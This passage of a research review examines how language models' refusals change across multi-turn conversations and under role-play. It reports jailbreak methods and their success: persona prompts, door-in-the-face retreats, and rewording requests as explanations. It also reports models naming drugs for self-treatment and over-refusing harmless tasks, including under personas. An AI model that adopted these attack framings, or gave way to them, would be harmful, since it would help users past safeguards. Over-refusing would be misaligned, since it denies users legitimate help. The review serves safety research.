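The two benchmarks count opposite responses to similar messages as correct. The model should refuse a user who says the question is "educational" in Jamil and Schmitt's conversations, but help a user who mentions a course in Zheng and colleagues'. The researchers know which purpose is real because they wrote the scripts, while the model can judge only from what the user says.

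One way to tell the cases apart is to combine everything the user has said into a single message. A model that refused at first is right to help later if the combined message deserves help, but it should keep refusing if the combined message deserves a refusal. "I have an abscess, I'm going to treat it myself, and what do doctors normally prescribe?" is still a request for help with self-treatment, so by this standard a model that refused the first message and answered the second has failed. The marketing student's combined message is a reasonable question about marketing, so a model that refused at first would be right to answer it.

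The test detects when a model changes its answer without relevant new information. It can't detect lies. Someone planning a scam can also claim to be taking a course, so a model that accepts every such claim will sometimes help a scammer.

CarryOnBench allows a rough comparison, because the researchers also tested a single message that combined the request with its purpose. Averaged over the 14 models, harmfulness was about 1.7 for first answers and 2.1 when the user stated the purpose at once. In conversations with clarification, the average for a single answer reached 2.56. Without any clarification, it still rose to 2.01. So knowing the purpose accounts for part of the change, but the models also gave away more over several turns than they did when told the purpose at once.

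That comparison depends on a judge model whose published instructions include the request and the answer but don't separately state the user's purpose. The judge may therefore have marked some good answers as harmful, both in conversations and when the user stated the purpose immediately.

How far the answer changes also matters. After clarification, Claude Haiku 4.5 met about 30 points more of the need and its violation rate rose by 4 points, while Qwen3-Next-80B met 45 points more and its violation rate rose by 56. The checklists leave out anything useful for harm, so a model could in principle meet the whole need without any violations. When a user explains a request, the right response is often to give the part of the answer that fits the explanation.

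Some readers may think Jamil and Schmitt are too strict, since the names of common antibiotics are in any textbook, and in many of the UNSAFE answers the models also told the user to go to hospital at once. But the user had promised to act on the answer, and some of the infections described need hospital treatment, which pills can't replace. Either way, the models were inconsistent, because they refused to name a drug in the first answer and then named one in the second, when it was no more acceptable to do so.

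### Training on whole conversations

One obvious remedy is to train models on conversations instead of single exchanges. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *SaFeR-Steer* with the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, which accepts images as well as text.

Hu and colleagues first measured how well ordinary safety training carries over to conversations. An existing method that uses single exchanges raised the smaller model's safety score from 48 to 73 on single requests and from 13 to 27 in conversations. The gain in conversations was 14 points, a little more than half the 25-point gain on single requests, so by this measure the training partly carried over. Hu and colleagues emphasise the drop from 73 to 27, but comparing the gains is safer because the two tests have different pass marks.

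Their own method starts by turning single requests into scripted conversations, some harmless and some harmful. One model then plays the user and another writes the answers. The researchers keep only conversations that are safe throughout and helpful on average, and fine-tune on those. In the last stage, a tutor model scores each answer and writes the next user message to exploit whatever weakness the answer revealed. If $r_t$ is the score of answer $t$, between 0 and 1, the reward for a conversation of $T$ turns is

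$$R=\lambda\,\min_t r_t+(1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the worst answer counts. Take four answers that score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Their average is a respectable 0.7, but with $\lambda$ at 0.5 the reward is only 0.4. A model can't make up for one bad answer with several good ones, which is sensible when one answer can give away everything the user wanted.

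The most useful experiment compares the two kinds of training data directly in the smaller model:

| Training | Safety score in conversations |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| Fine-tuning on single exchanges | 21.8 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 17.1 |
| Fine-tuning on conversations | 41.6 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 55.5 |

Training on conversations worked much better than training on single exchanges. Some of the advantage may come from quantity, since the conversations used for fine-tuning average about six turns and so contain more answers. The score was still 51.1 without the tutor's adaptive messages, so they mattered less than one might expect. Training on conversations also raised the smaller model's score on single requests from 48 to 82.

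The test conversations came from a process similar to the one that produced the training data, so the results could overstate how well the method works. On SafeMT, a separate benchmark, the smaller model's safety score rose from 42 to 67, so the improvement extends beyond the researchers' own test. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) reports gains on SafeMT from a similar approach. In that paper too, reinforcement learning worked better after a first stage that taught the model to refuse, this time using templates.

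All this could produce a model that keeps refusing everyone, including the marketing student. Hu and colleagues' models became both safer and more helpful by the researchers' own scores, which is encouraging. But their main tests don't show whether a user can still change a refusal by giving a good explanation.

Another training method, tested in *TRACE* (2026), can make a model refuse many more harmless prompts. Before the training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 5.5% of a set of harmless prompts. At the mildest setting, it refused 12.2% of them, and multi-turn attacks succeeded 31.3% of the time. At the strongest setting, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time, but the model refused almost half of the harmless prompts. The mild setting looks like the better trade-off. A rival method caused about as many needless refusals as the mild setting (11.8%), but 59.3% of attacks still succeeded.

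## Is it the conversation that changes the answer, or only more attempts?

A model that answers three messages has three chances to give an unsafe answer. Jamil and Schmitt's overall failure rate, like that of Liao and colleagues, counts a conversation as unsafe if any answer in it is unsafe. Adding turns can therefore never lower this rate, and can raise it even if the model is no more likely to fail at the end of a conversation than at the start.

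If a model fails with probability $p$ each time it answers, and the answers are independent, the chance of at least one failure in $T$ turns is

$$1-(1-p)^T$$

If each answer independently had a 1% chance of failing, 6.8% of seven-turn conversations and 63% of 100-turn conversations would contain at least one failure. *TRACE* gives a looser limit that does not assume independence: the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the chances at each turn.

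The high-risk share also rises when researchers count users instead of conversations. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) scored each real health conversation, drawn from four countries, by its least safe answer. About one conversation in five was high-risk, but 52 to 62% of users, depending on the country, had at least one such conversation. If each user had four independent conversations, each with a one-in-five chance of being high-risk, 59% of users would have at least one.

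Counting the worst answer is a reasonable way to measure exposure to harm, since a later refusal can't undo advice the user has already read. But this measure doesn't show whether the earlier conversation changed the model's behaviour.

### The arithmetic for the medical conversations

In Jamil and Schmitt's three-turn medical conversations, 26.4% of first answers were UNSAFE. If each answer had failed independently at that rate, about 60% of conversations (1 − 0.736³) would have contained an UNSAFE answer, but 71.6% did. Of the conversations that began with a SAFE answer, about 46% (1 − 0.736²) would have contained an UNSAFE answer in the two remaining turns, but 61.4% did (the collapse rate).

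The table repeats the calculation for each model, using that model's own first-answer rate. "Ceiling" means the most that repeated attempts at that rate would produce.

| Model | Any UNSAFE answer, ceiling | Any UNSAFE answer, observed | Collapse, ceiling | Collapse, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 38.2% | 35.6% | 27.4% | 24.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.2% | 49.0% | 29.8% | 38.8% |
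| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.8% | 58.8% | 36.0% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.6% | 74.2% | 36.6% | 67.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 71.0% | 80.8% | 56.2% | 70.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 57.5% | 86.6% | 43.4% | 81.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.9% | 90.6% | 79.8% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 97.2% | 44.9% | 96.2% |
| All | 60.1% | 71.6% | 45.8% | 61.4% |

Six of the eight models exceed both ceilings, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's collapse rate is more than double its ceiling.

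These figures are upper limits because some scenarios are harder for a model than others. Suppose a model failed in 50% of its answers to half the scenarios and 2.8% of its answers to the other half. The average would still be 26.4%, but only 48% of conversations would contain a failure, because many of the failures would be in the same conversations. The collapse rate would be 29%, because a safe first answer would be more likely to come from an easy scenario. If 26.4% of scenarios always led to a failure and the others never did, the extra turns would not increase the share of conversations with a failure.

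In general, if $q$ is a scenario's failure rate, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-q)^3\big]\ \ge\ \big(1-\mathbb{E}[q]\big)^3$$

The left side is the share of conversations with no failure, and the right side is what that share would be if every scenario had the average failure rate. Variation between scenarios can therefore only increase that share.

In Jamil and Schmitt's data, the second answer was UNSAFE more often after an UNSAFE first answer (88.8%) than after a SAFE one (53.7%). If one unsafe answer instead made another less likely, the failures would be spread over more conversations and the ceilings could be too low. By the limit in *TRACE*, three answers with a 26.4% failure rate could then produce failures in up to 79% of conversations.

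A model can also get worse without exceeding its ceiling. Llama 4 Maverick's unsafe rate rose by 28 points between the first answer and the second, but the model stayed just under both ceilings because it kept failing in the same conversations. Comparing the unsafe rate turn by turn is more direct, because extra attempts don't raise the failure rate of any single turn. Across all eight models, the unsafe rate more than doubled at the second message.

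The calculation gives a different result for Liao and colleagues' conversations with AI companions. In their seven-turn test, about 4.6% of first answers were unsafe. Seven independent attempts at that rate would produce at least one failure in 28.1% of conversations, the same share they observed. Because the models varied widely, repetition alone would actually produce fewer failures than this, so something else probably contributed. Still, the rise from one turn to seven is much weaker evidence of a change in behaviour than it looks.

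### Earlier turns or different questions?

Even in the medical conversations, the excess over the ceiling doesn't show that the earlier turns made the models more compliant, because the second and third messages were worded differently from the first. A model might answer unsafely when asked what treatment someone else received, even if that question opened the conversation.

New wording probably mattered more than chance. Jamil and Schmitt set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 0 wherever the provider allowed it. In Larsen's tests, repeating a prompt at that setting changed the label for 7.8% of prompts, compared with 19.4% at a temperature of 1. Asking the same medical question three times would therefore have amounted to fewer independent attempts than the independence calculation assumes.

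A researcher could separate the effect of the conversation history from that of the wording by sending each follow-up as the first message in a new conversation, with the symptoms and the self-treatment plan included. *TAF-MED* doesn't make this comparison. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) makes a similar one in its study of how models talk about themselves in therapy-style interviews. It asked the same questions in the same order, either in one continuous conversation or each in a new one.

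Another complication Jamil and Schmitt mention is that a model that named the type of drug while refusing then faced a different conversation from one that hadn't. They suggest giving every model the same safe first answer. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) used a related method on ordinary tasks, replaying finished conversations with the same user messages but changing the assistant's earlier answers.

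Salmani and Lewis report the share of safe answers at each turn, which avoids the problem of counting the worst answer. But they acknowledge that repetition, length, the user's messages and the model's earlier answers all change together in their conversations, so their study can't separate these effects either.

### The same request after four openings

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, kept the final request identical and changed only what came before it. Door-in-the-face is a persuasion technique in which someone makes a large request, gets refused, and then asks for something smaller. In the original field experiment with people, published in 1975, 50.0% agreed to the smaller request after refusing a larger one, against 16.7% of those who heard only the smaller one.

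Jordan tested nine models in August 2026 under four conditions:

- Cold: the smaller request is the only message.
- After a refused larger request: the user first asks for a more extreme version of the same thing, which the model is expected to refuse.
- After a harmless exchange: the user first asks a factual question on the same topic, and the model answers it.
- After an unrelated refusal: the user first makes an extreme request about another topic, which the model is again expected to refuse.

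Each of the 60 smaller requests was for an opinion about real institutions, such as which advertising agency is the most complacent about its known problems. The larger version was for the model to rank every agency, call the ranking objectively correct, and insult anyone who disagreed. The harmless question was about the services advertising agencies offer.

Every model received each request ten times per condition. Two judge models from other companies saw only the final request and its answer, and Jordan counted the answer as compliance only if both agreed. If $\bar p_i$ is the compliance rate for request $i$, the effect of an opening is the average difference over the $n=60$ requests:

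$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\bar p_i^{\,\text{opening}}-\bar p_i^{\,\text{cold}}\right)$$

The wording of each request stays the same across conditions and only the last answer counts, so neither wording nor extra attempts can explain a difference in compliance rates. The table gives these rates.

| Model | Cold | After harmless exchange | After unrelated refusal | After refused larger request |
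|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 44.0% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 16.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 13.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 35.3% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 33.0% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
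| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 2.0% | 12.0% |

The figures for unrelated refusals come from a second set of conversations, in which the cold rates were within about 2 points of those shown.

Earlier turns clearly changed the answers, but in opposite directions for different models. After the larger request, Opus 5 complied more than twice as often as it did with no earlier turns, while Gemini 3.1 Pro almost stopped complying. Four of the five Claude models became more compliant. Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro became less compliant, and the small changes in the other two models could be chance.

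A harmless exchange lowered compliance in all nine models, by about 18 points on average. The drops for Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.5 were not statistically significant, but their compliance was already low. So a longer conversation doesn't necessarily weaken a refusal, even when the user has said nothing objectionable.

This is also why the choice of baseline matters. The larger request seems to have raised Haiku 4.5's compliance from 0.3% to 13.8% compared with a harmless exchange, but it lowered compliance by 16 points compared with a cold request. Jordan calculates that using the harmless exchange as the baseline would reverse the conclusion for five of the nine models.

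All nine models complied more often after refusing a larger version of the request than after refusing something unrelated, although for two of them the difference could be chance. Retreating to a smaller request therefore seems to make compliance more likely in general. The models differ in how much the earlier turn and refusal themselves reduce compliance, and in Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 even an unrelated refusal increased it.

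Jordan suggests that a model's later answers stay consistent with the reason it gave for refusing. If the reason was that a ranking shouldn't be presented as objective fact, the model can offer an opinion without contradicting itself. If the reason was the task itself, it also applies to a smaller version of the task. This explanation fits the results, but Jordan didn't test it by changing the reason in the refusal.

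### How far the result extends

Opus 5 fully refused only 57.5% of the larger requests. In many of the other conversations it gave a partial answer that already contained much of the ranking, and it then complied with the smaller request about 97% of the time. Those conversations account for part of the headline figure. After a full refusal, the model complied 42.3% of the time. Comparing that with the overall cold rate would understate the effect, because the conversations with full refusals involved harder requests on average. When Jordan kept only the full refusals and compared each request with its own cold rate, compliance was still 27 or 34 points higher, depending on the weighting.

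The requests are also mild and closely related, such as those for opinions about advertising agencies and airlines. Jordan never used the openings with clearly harmful requests, such as those for instructions for making a weapon.

Jordan repeated the experiment on prompts from public benchmarks that six of the models sometimes refused and sometimes answered. No model became significantly more compliant after refusing a larger request. GPT-5 mini's compliance rate rose the most, by 4 points, while Opus 5's fell by 13. Opus 5 had only 30 prompts, with one attempt per condition, so its true change could plausibly be anywhere from a 33-point fall to a 7-point rise. The drop after a harmless exchange also disappeared on these prompts.

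Most of the refused benchmark requests asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. Jordan had 265 of these rewritten as requests for an explanation of the same topic and sent each one four times with no prior conversation. The models answered 263 of them all four times, when about 29 would be expected if the rewriting had made no difference. Jordan did not compare these with rewrites that still asked for usable content, so some of the effect could come from rewording in general.

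This result matters for the medical conversations because some of Jamil and Schmitt's most effective follow-ups turned a request for treatment into a request for general education. If a similar change can remove a refusal without any earlier conversation, wording could explain much of the excess over the ceiling.

### Giving every model the same earlier answer

Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Same Request, Different Boundary*, wrote the earlier answers themselves to give each request a fixed history, whereas Jordan's models wrote their own refusals. They sent eight models the same 50 cybersecurity requests, which could serve either defence or attack. In the conversations with a history, the same request had already appeared twice, and both times a fabricated answer had either refused or accepted it.

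The models fully complied with 75.3% of cold requests, 57.8% of requests that followed fabricated refusals and 81.0% of those that followed fabricated acceptances. Compliance fell after fabricated refusals in all eight models, from 38 requests to 19 in GLM-5 but only from 48 to 46 in Qwen3-Next. Most of the lost compliance became partial answers, which rose from 76 to 128 out of 400, while outright refusals rose from 9 to 35.

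In a smaller test with 20 of the requests, the researchers also measured compliance after an accepted request on an unrelated topic, resetting a password. Compliance was 42% after refusals, 68% after the password request was accepted and 77% after the same request was accepted. An accepting tone therefore seems to carry over between topics. When Yang and colleagues repeated the main comparison on a smaller set, the drop after refusals appeared again, but the rise after acceptances did not.

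Claude Opus 4.6 complied less often after a fabricated refusal, while the Opus models in Jordan's study complied at least as often after refusing something. The studies used different model versions, but their requests also differed in a way that fits Jordan's explanation. Yang and colleagues repeated the exact request the assistant had refused, so complying would have contradicted the earlier answer.

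Longer conversations made models more cautious in two other tests, although both are weaker at isolating the effect of conversation history. Yang and colleagues led up to a request with an explanation, a check of whether the task was possible and a simple example. Full compliance fell from 74.2% when the request was made on its own to 57.2% after this lead-up, but the wording also differed, because the last message in the conversation asked for another version of the example. *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026) reported that older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave unsafe responses in 5.2% of multi-turn conversations and 14.7% of single-turn ones.

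Sometimes an earlier message should change the answer. *DailySafe* (2026) edited one earlier user message to keep or remove a danger, such as whether a vehicle was too tall for a garage, and left the final request and the assistant's earlier answers the same. GPT-6 Sol went along with the user's plan in 17.2% of trials when the danger was present and 85.0% when it was not. A model that ignored the earlier messages would do badly on this test.

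### Do early refusals protect later answers?

Studies that only observe conversations often find that early refusals are correlated with later ones. In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025) had an automated attacker talk to six models for five turns. Attacks succeeded in 54.7% of all conversations, but in only 6.64% of those where the model refused the first message. About 29% of first answers were refusals, so the success rate in the other conversations must have been around 74%.

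The researchers argue that the refusal stays in the conversation and makes the model harder to attack. But as in the medical conversations, early refusals may occur in the cases where the model was most likely to refuse anyway. A request that draws an immediate refusal is probably more blatant, and the model might well refuse it a second time even if it couldn't see its first answer.

In Jordan's experiment, refusing a larger request made four models more willing to grant the smaller one. Yang and colleagues' fabricated refusals made models more cautious, but they lowered full compliance by only 17.5 points, far less than the roughly 68-point gap between the two groups of conversations in the attack study. The comparison is rough because the models, requests and measures differ, but it suggests that most of the gap comes from which requests the models refused in the first place.

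## How do role-play, fiction and simulation change refusals?

How a request is framed can change refusal far more than the earlier answers did in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, placed harmful requests from two standard benchmarks inside four role-play prompts. Four open models refused 41.0 to 99.4% of the plain requests, depending on the model and benchmark, but only 0 to 10.4% of the same requests inside role-play.

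Part of that drop may come from a change in the system prompt rather than from the role-play. Three of the models had a system prompt describing a helpful assistant for the plain requests but not for the role-play prompts. However, refusals also fell sharply in the fourth model, Gemma, which had no system prompt in either case.

### Four framings and three explanations

"Role-play" is a loose term, and users can change the setting of a request in at least four ways:

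- An assigned character: the user or developer tells the model to speak as someone else, such as a pirate or a corrupt official.
- A story: the model writes about characters but remains the author.
- A hypothetical case: the user asks what would happen, or what someone would do, under made-up conditions.
- A simulated scenario: the model takes the situation to be a game, a simulation or a test. The user may say so, or the model may come to treat it that way by itself, as Mack's steered model did.

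Real prompts often combine these. Chowdhury and colleagues' prompts, for example, each contain a character, a scenario and instructions about the answer.

There are three competing explanations for why role-play, fiction and simulation weaken refusals. One is that the model speaks as another character, such as a pirate, who has no reason to refuse as the helpful assistant would. If so, a model should comply more often the further its internal state is from its usual one.

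Another possible explanation is that the model mistakenly treats a harmful request as less serious because nothing in the scenario is real. If so, the model's internal signs of harm should weaken.

The third is that the model reasonably treats fiction as legitimate. Many novels depict crime, and a writer who wants a burglary scene isn't planning a burglary, so refusing would be over-refusal. But this reason only justifies writing the scene, so a model acting on it should leave out details that would help a reader commit the crime.

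### How the Assistant Axis is computed

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on the first explanation. A model that has only learned to predict text can continue it in the voice of almost any character. Later training makes one character, the helpful assistant, the default. The researchers looked for that default in the activations of three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B).

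The researchers began with 275 roles, from consultant and tutor to ghost and hive. They combined five system prompts for each role with the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge model labelled how fully the model had taken on the role in each answer. For every role with at least ten suitable answers, the researchers averaged the model's activations over all the tokens in those answers. They did the same for answers the model gave to the same questions as itself.

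The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two kinds of average:

$$v=\bar a_{\text{assistant}}-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar a_k$$

Here $\bar a_{\text{assistant}}$ is the average when the model answers as itself, and $\bar a_k$ is the average for the $k$th of the $K$ roles it fully played. The method is the same as for the refusal direction, except that the two groups differ in who is speaking instead of whether the request is harmful. The dot product of any other answer's activations with $v$ gives that answer's position on the axis. A high value means the model's state is close to its usual one.

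Subtracting any two averages gives some direction, so the existence of the axis proves little by itself. Lu and colleagues found more convincing evidence using principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. They applied it to the role vectors without the default assistant and found much the same direction as the axis, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. Roles such as evaluator and consultant lay at one end, and roles such as bard and ghost lay towards the other. When they then added the default assistant, it fell very close to the evaluator end.

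These models therefore seem to distinguish characters mainly by how closely each one resembles the assistant, at least for this list of roles, which another language model helped to write. The base version of Gemma, which had no chat training, has nearly the same main direction. This suggests that chat training selects a character from those the model has already learned instead of creating a new one.

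### Harmful answers with and without a persona

Lu and colleagues sampled 1,100 pairs of a persona prompt and a harmful question, covering 44 categories of harm. With the persona prompts, 65.3 to 88.5% of answers were harmful, depending on the model, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% for the questions alone.

These figures show that a model can refuse nearly every request in a set when asked without role-play, and still comply with most of them when it plays a character. The role-play prompts were taken from an existing set of jailbreaks, and they assigned characters who seemed likely to comply, so the figures don't show how an ordinary role would affect refusals.

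Steering the models towards the assistant end of the axis made harmful answers much less common, which supports the first explanation. Refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. More often, the model still engaged with the question but suggested something harmless, so counting only refusals would have missed most of the improvement.

Steering the other way, with the persona prompts still in place, raised the rate of harmful answers only slightly. That isn't strong evidence against the explanation, because the rate was already too high to rise much.

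The third explanation may account for some of these answers, because some of the characters had extremist views and a novelist might have good reason to want such a character's opinions. It can't easily account for the practical advice on causing harm that some characters also gave.

### Does a role carry over to unrelated questions?

In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues used ordinary roles as well as sinister ones and asked harmful questions unrelated to the role. They combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to make 2,750 first turns. They followed each first turn with 440 harmful questions, each in a separate conversation, and recorded how often the second answer was harmful.

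The further the first answer was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the second answer was harmful. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position on the axis accounts for about 15 to 27% of the variation between first turns in how often a harmful answer followed.

How often a model gives harmful answers depends on which character it plays, as well as how far that character is from the default assistant. Angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant, but the demons gave more harmful answers. When a model's first answer was near the assistant end, its second was very rarely harmful. Staying close to the default therefore seems to protect a model's refusals, while moving away makes harmful answers possible but not inevitable.

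This is good evidence that playing a role also affects a model's answers to questions that aren't about the role. It is weaker evidence of a lasting effect, because the instruction to play the role was still in the model's input when the user asked the harmful question. Researchers could test for a lasting effect by having the user end the role-play before asking the harmful question.

### Persona drift

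A model can also move away from its assistant persona without being asked to play a role, which Lu and colleagues call persona drift. They had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four topics. The model under test had no system prompt.

The models stayed in their usual range during coding and writing help, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. All three models did this, whichever of three language models played the user.

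The researchers then tested how well the user's latest message predicted the next answer's position on the axis. They turned each of about 15,000 messages into a list of numbers representing its meaning and fitted a regression, a formula that predicts one quantity from others. The formula explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the answer's position ($R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10% of the variation in the change in position since the previous answer ($R^2$ of 0.10).

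The latest message did not predict the change in the model's position well, which suggests that the model largely takes up a new position in response to each message rather than moving a little further from its previous one. Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit kept it near the assistant persona. It moved away when users described their emotional pain, asked for writing in a particular voice, or pressed it to reflect on its own nature.

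The researchers acknowledge that the latest message depends on the conversation before it. A distressed message at turn ten usually follows other distressed messages, so it may predict the model's position partly because it reflects what the earlier turns were about. Sending the same message at the start of a new conversation would separate its effect from that of the earlier turns, as it would for Jamil and Schmitt's medical follow-ups.

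The drift experiment also measured only the model's position, not its refusals. The link to harmful answers comes from the two-turn test, where the researchers assigned the roles. The drift experiment therefore doesn't show that a model that has drifted during a therapy-like conversation would also refuse less, though this is plausible.

Models can also return to their usual range after role-play. In one conversation, a user had Qwen play a character who trades in illegal financial information, and at first it consistently gave unethical information. Several requests for ordinary explanations then brought it back to its usual range, and it refused the next harmful question in about half of the repeated runs. However, that question concerned a different offence, so the model might have refused it more often even without the ordinary requests.

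### Activation capping

If distance from the assistant makes harmful answers more likely, limiting that distance should prevent some of them. Lu and colleagues do this with activation capping, which changes the activations $h$ to

$$h' = h - v\,\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\ 0)$$

where $v$ is the axis scaled to length one, $\langle h,v\rangle$ is the model's position on it, and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose $\tau$ is 5. At position 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds $3v$ and moves the model up to 5. At position 8, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes.

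The researchers chose $\tau$ from the positions of 912,000 answers, some given as the assistant and some in other roles. The 25th percentile worked best. Capping a single layer wasn't enough, so they capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the second half of each model.

With these settings, the rate of harmful answers to the persona prompts fell by nearly 60%. Scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence stayed about the same, and a few rose slightly. In replays of simulated conversations where the uncapped models had encouraged a user's delusions or isolation, the capped models were more cautious and suggested contact with other people.

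A 60% reduction from rates between 65.3% and 88.5% would still leave between 26% and 35% of answers harmful, far more than without a persona prompt. The researchers also chose the settings based on results from the same kinds of test they then reported, so the reduction could be smaller on new jailbreaks.

They also didn't use a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful. Qwen still agreed to play the trader under capping, which suggests that the method doesn't eliminate role-play, but one conversation provides little evidence about over-refusal. None of the models was a leading commercial system, and none reasoned in writing before answering.

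### Characters that fade over 100 rounds

A model can move in the opposite direction, from an assigned character back to the assistant. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, assigned eight fictional characters to seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. Each conversation lasted more than 100 rounds. In half of them, the user interviewed the character about its life and opinions, and in the other half, the user asked for help with everyday tasks such as recipes and travel plans.

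The researchers cut each finished conversation at ten points, from no history to the full length, and added a test question after each cut, because running a separate long conversation for every question would have been too expensive. This method gave every question at a given length the same history and prevented harmful questions from influencing later ones.

The safety test was XSTest, a set of harmful questions and harmless ones that resemble them. At the start, models with a persona refused fewer harmful questions and more harmless ones than the same models without a persona. A persona can therefore make a model worse on both kinds of question, which an average refusal rate could hide.

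As the conversations grew longer, the models refused more of the harmful questions and behaved more like the versions without a character. They also stayed in character less well, particularly when the user asked for help with tasks. This agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that practical requests keep a model close to its assistant persona. As in Jordan's experiment, harmless earlier turns did not weaken refusals.

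The return to normal was incomplete, because refusals of harmless questions increased during the interviews. The versions with and without a character differed less in larger models, but some differences remained even in the largest.

The judge model counted an answer as a refusal only if it explicitly declined, so a character who dodged a harmful question with a joke counted as complying. Some of the apparent loss of safety at the start may therefore be harmless evasion. If so, the refusal rate would have risen as the model gradually dropped the character and replaced those evasions with plain refusals, even if the amount of harmful information stayed the same.

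### When a persona causes over-refusal

In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) studied over-refusal by asking 16 open models to adopt one of 15 personas, defined by gender, race, religion or disability. They then gave the models harmless classification tasks, such as rating how offensive a text was. The table shows how often five of the models refused to rate offensiveness.

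| Model | No persona | With a persona |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 75.0% | 87.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.4% | 23.5% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 0.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The persona caused all or nearly all of the refusals in Qwen1.5 and Gemma 2, but Llama 2 refused most of the time without one. Averaged over all 16 models, personas led to refusals more often when the task was to rate offensiveness (14.7% of the time) than when it was to judge whether one sentence followed from another (1.4%).

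Refusal rates also depended on the persona the model was asked to adopt. Across the models, they were highest for a Black persona (14.7%) and lowest for an able-bodied one (4.2%). A few models with very high rates account for much of this difference.

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work probably overestimated the effect of personas, since the choice of model and task often matters more. Newer Llama and Qwen models hardly refused, although Gemma 2 refused more than the first Gemma. They detected refusals by looking for stock openings, including statements that the model is an AI, so some of the answers they counted may have rejected the persona rather than the task.

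These personas differ from Lu and colleagues' in purpose and content. A persona jailbreak assigns the model a character who would want to help with something harmful. A prompt that mentions someone's race or religion adds a sensitive topic to a harmless task, and a model that relies on surface cues may refuse because of the topic.

### Does the model still recognise the harm?

If the second explanation is right and the model misjudges the stakes, successful jailbreaks should make its activations resemble those for harmless requests. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) tested this in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* with 26 types of jailbreak, including role-play, invented scenarios and tricks unrelated to fiction. They found a harmfulness direction by comparing the activations for harmful questions with those for harmless rewrites of them. In most of the models, successful jailbreaks moved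 the activations away from the harmful side.

But a bigger move did not reliably mean a more successful jailbreak. The researchers computed a vector for each type of jailbreak, and subtracting one type's vector often restored refusals of requests that used another type. The vectors remained similar to one another even after the researchers removed the harmfulness direction. Weakening the model's representation of harm therefore seems to be part of how jailbreaks work, but not all of it. Most of the models tested were fairly old and easy to jailbreak.

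Chowdhury and colleagues looked at where in the prompt the sense of harm weakens. They wrote a harmless counterpart for each harmful request, keeping the topic and format the same. Let $r$ be the average difference in activations between the harmful and harmless versions without role-play, and $\delta$ the same difference with role-play. Their score is

$$\rho=\frac{\langle\delta,r\rangle}{\|r\|^2}$$

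leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A score of 1 means that role-play leaves the difference as strong as before in its original direction, and 0 means that nothing is left of it in that direction.

The researchers measured this at the words of the request and at the last tokens before the answer, using only requests that the model refused without role-play. The table gives the scores on AdvBench for the later layers of three models.

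| Where measured | Role-play removed the refusal | Model still refused |
|---|---|---|
| At the request | 0.75–0.80 | not compared here |
| Just before the answer | 0.09–0.14 | 0.26–0.30 |

So the models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones while processing the request, but that distinction was much weaker by the time they began to answer. This is evidence against the simplest version of the second explanation, in which the model never detects the harm. It could also reconcile the two studies, because Ball and colleagues built their main harmfulness direction from the end of the prompt, where the distinction may already have weakened.

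The result doesn't show that role-play blocks a signal from the request to the answer, because the role-play instructions all come before the last tokens and could affect the activations there in other ways.

Changing those activations did change the answers. When Chowdhury and colleagues added back the missing difference just before the answer, refusal reached 100% in some settings, although they tested this on the same requests they had used to compute the difference. In later tests on held-out requests, steering against the scenario's effect reduced harmful compliance in all four models when the prompt contained no character. But it also raised refusals of harmless requests, by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma.

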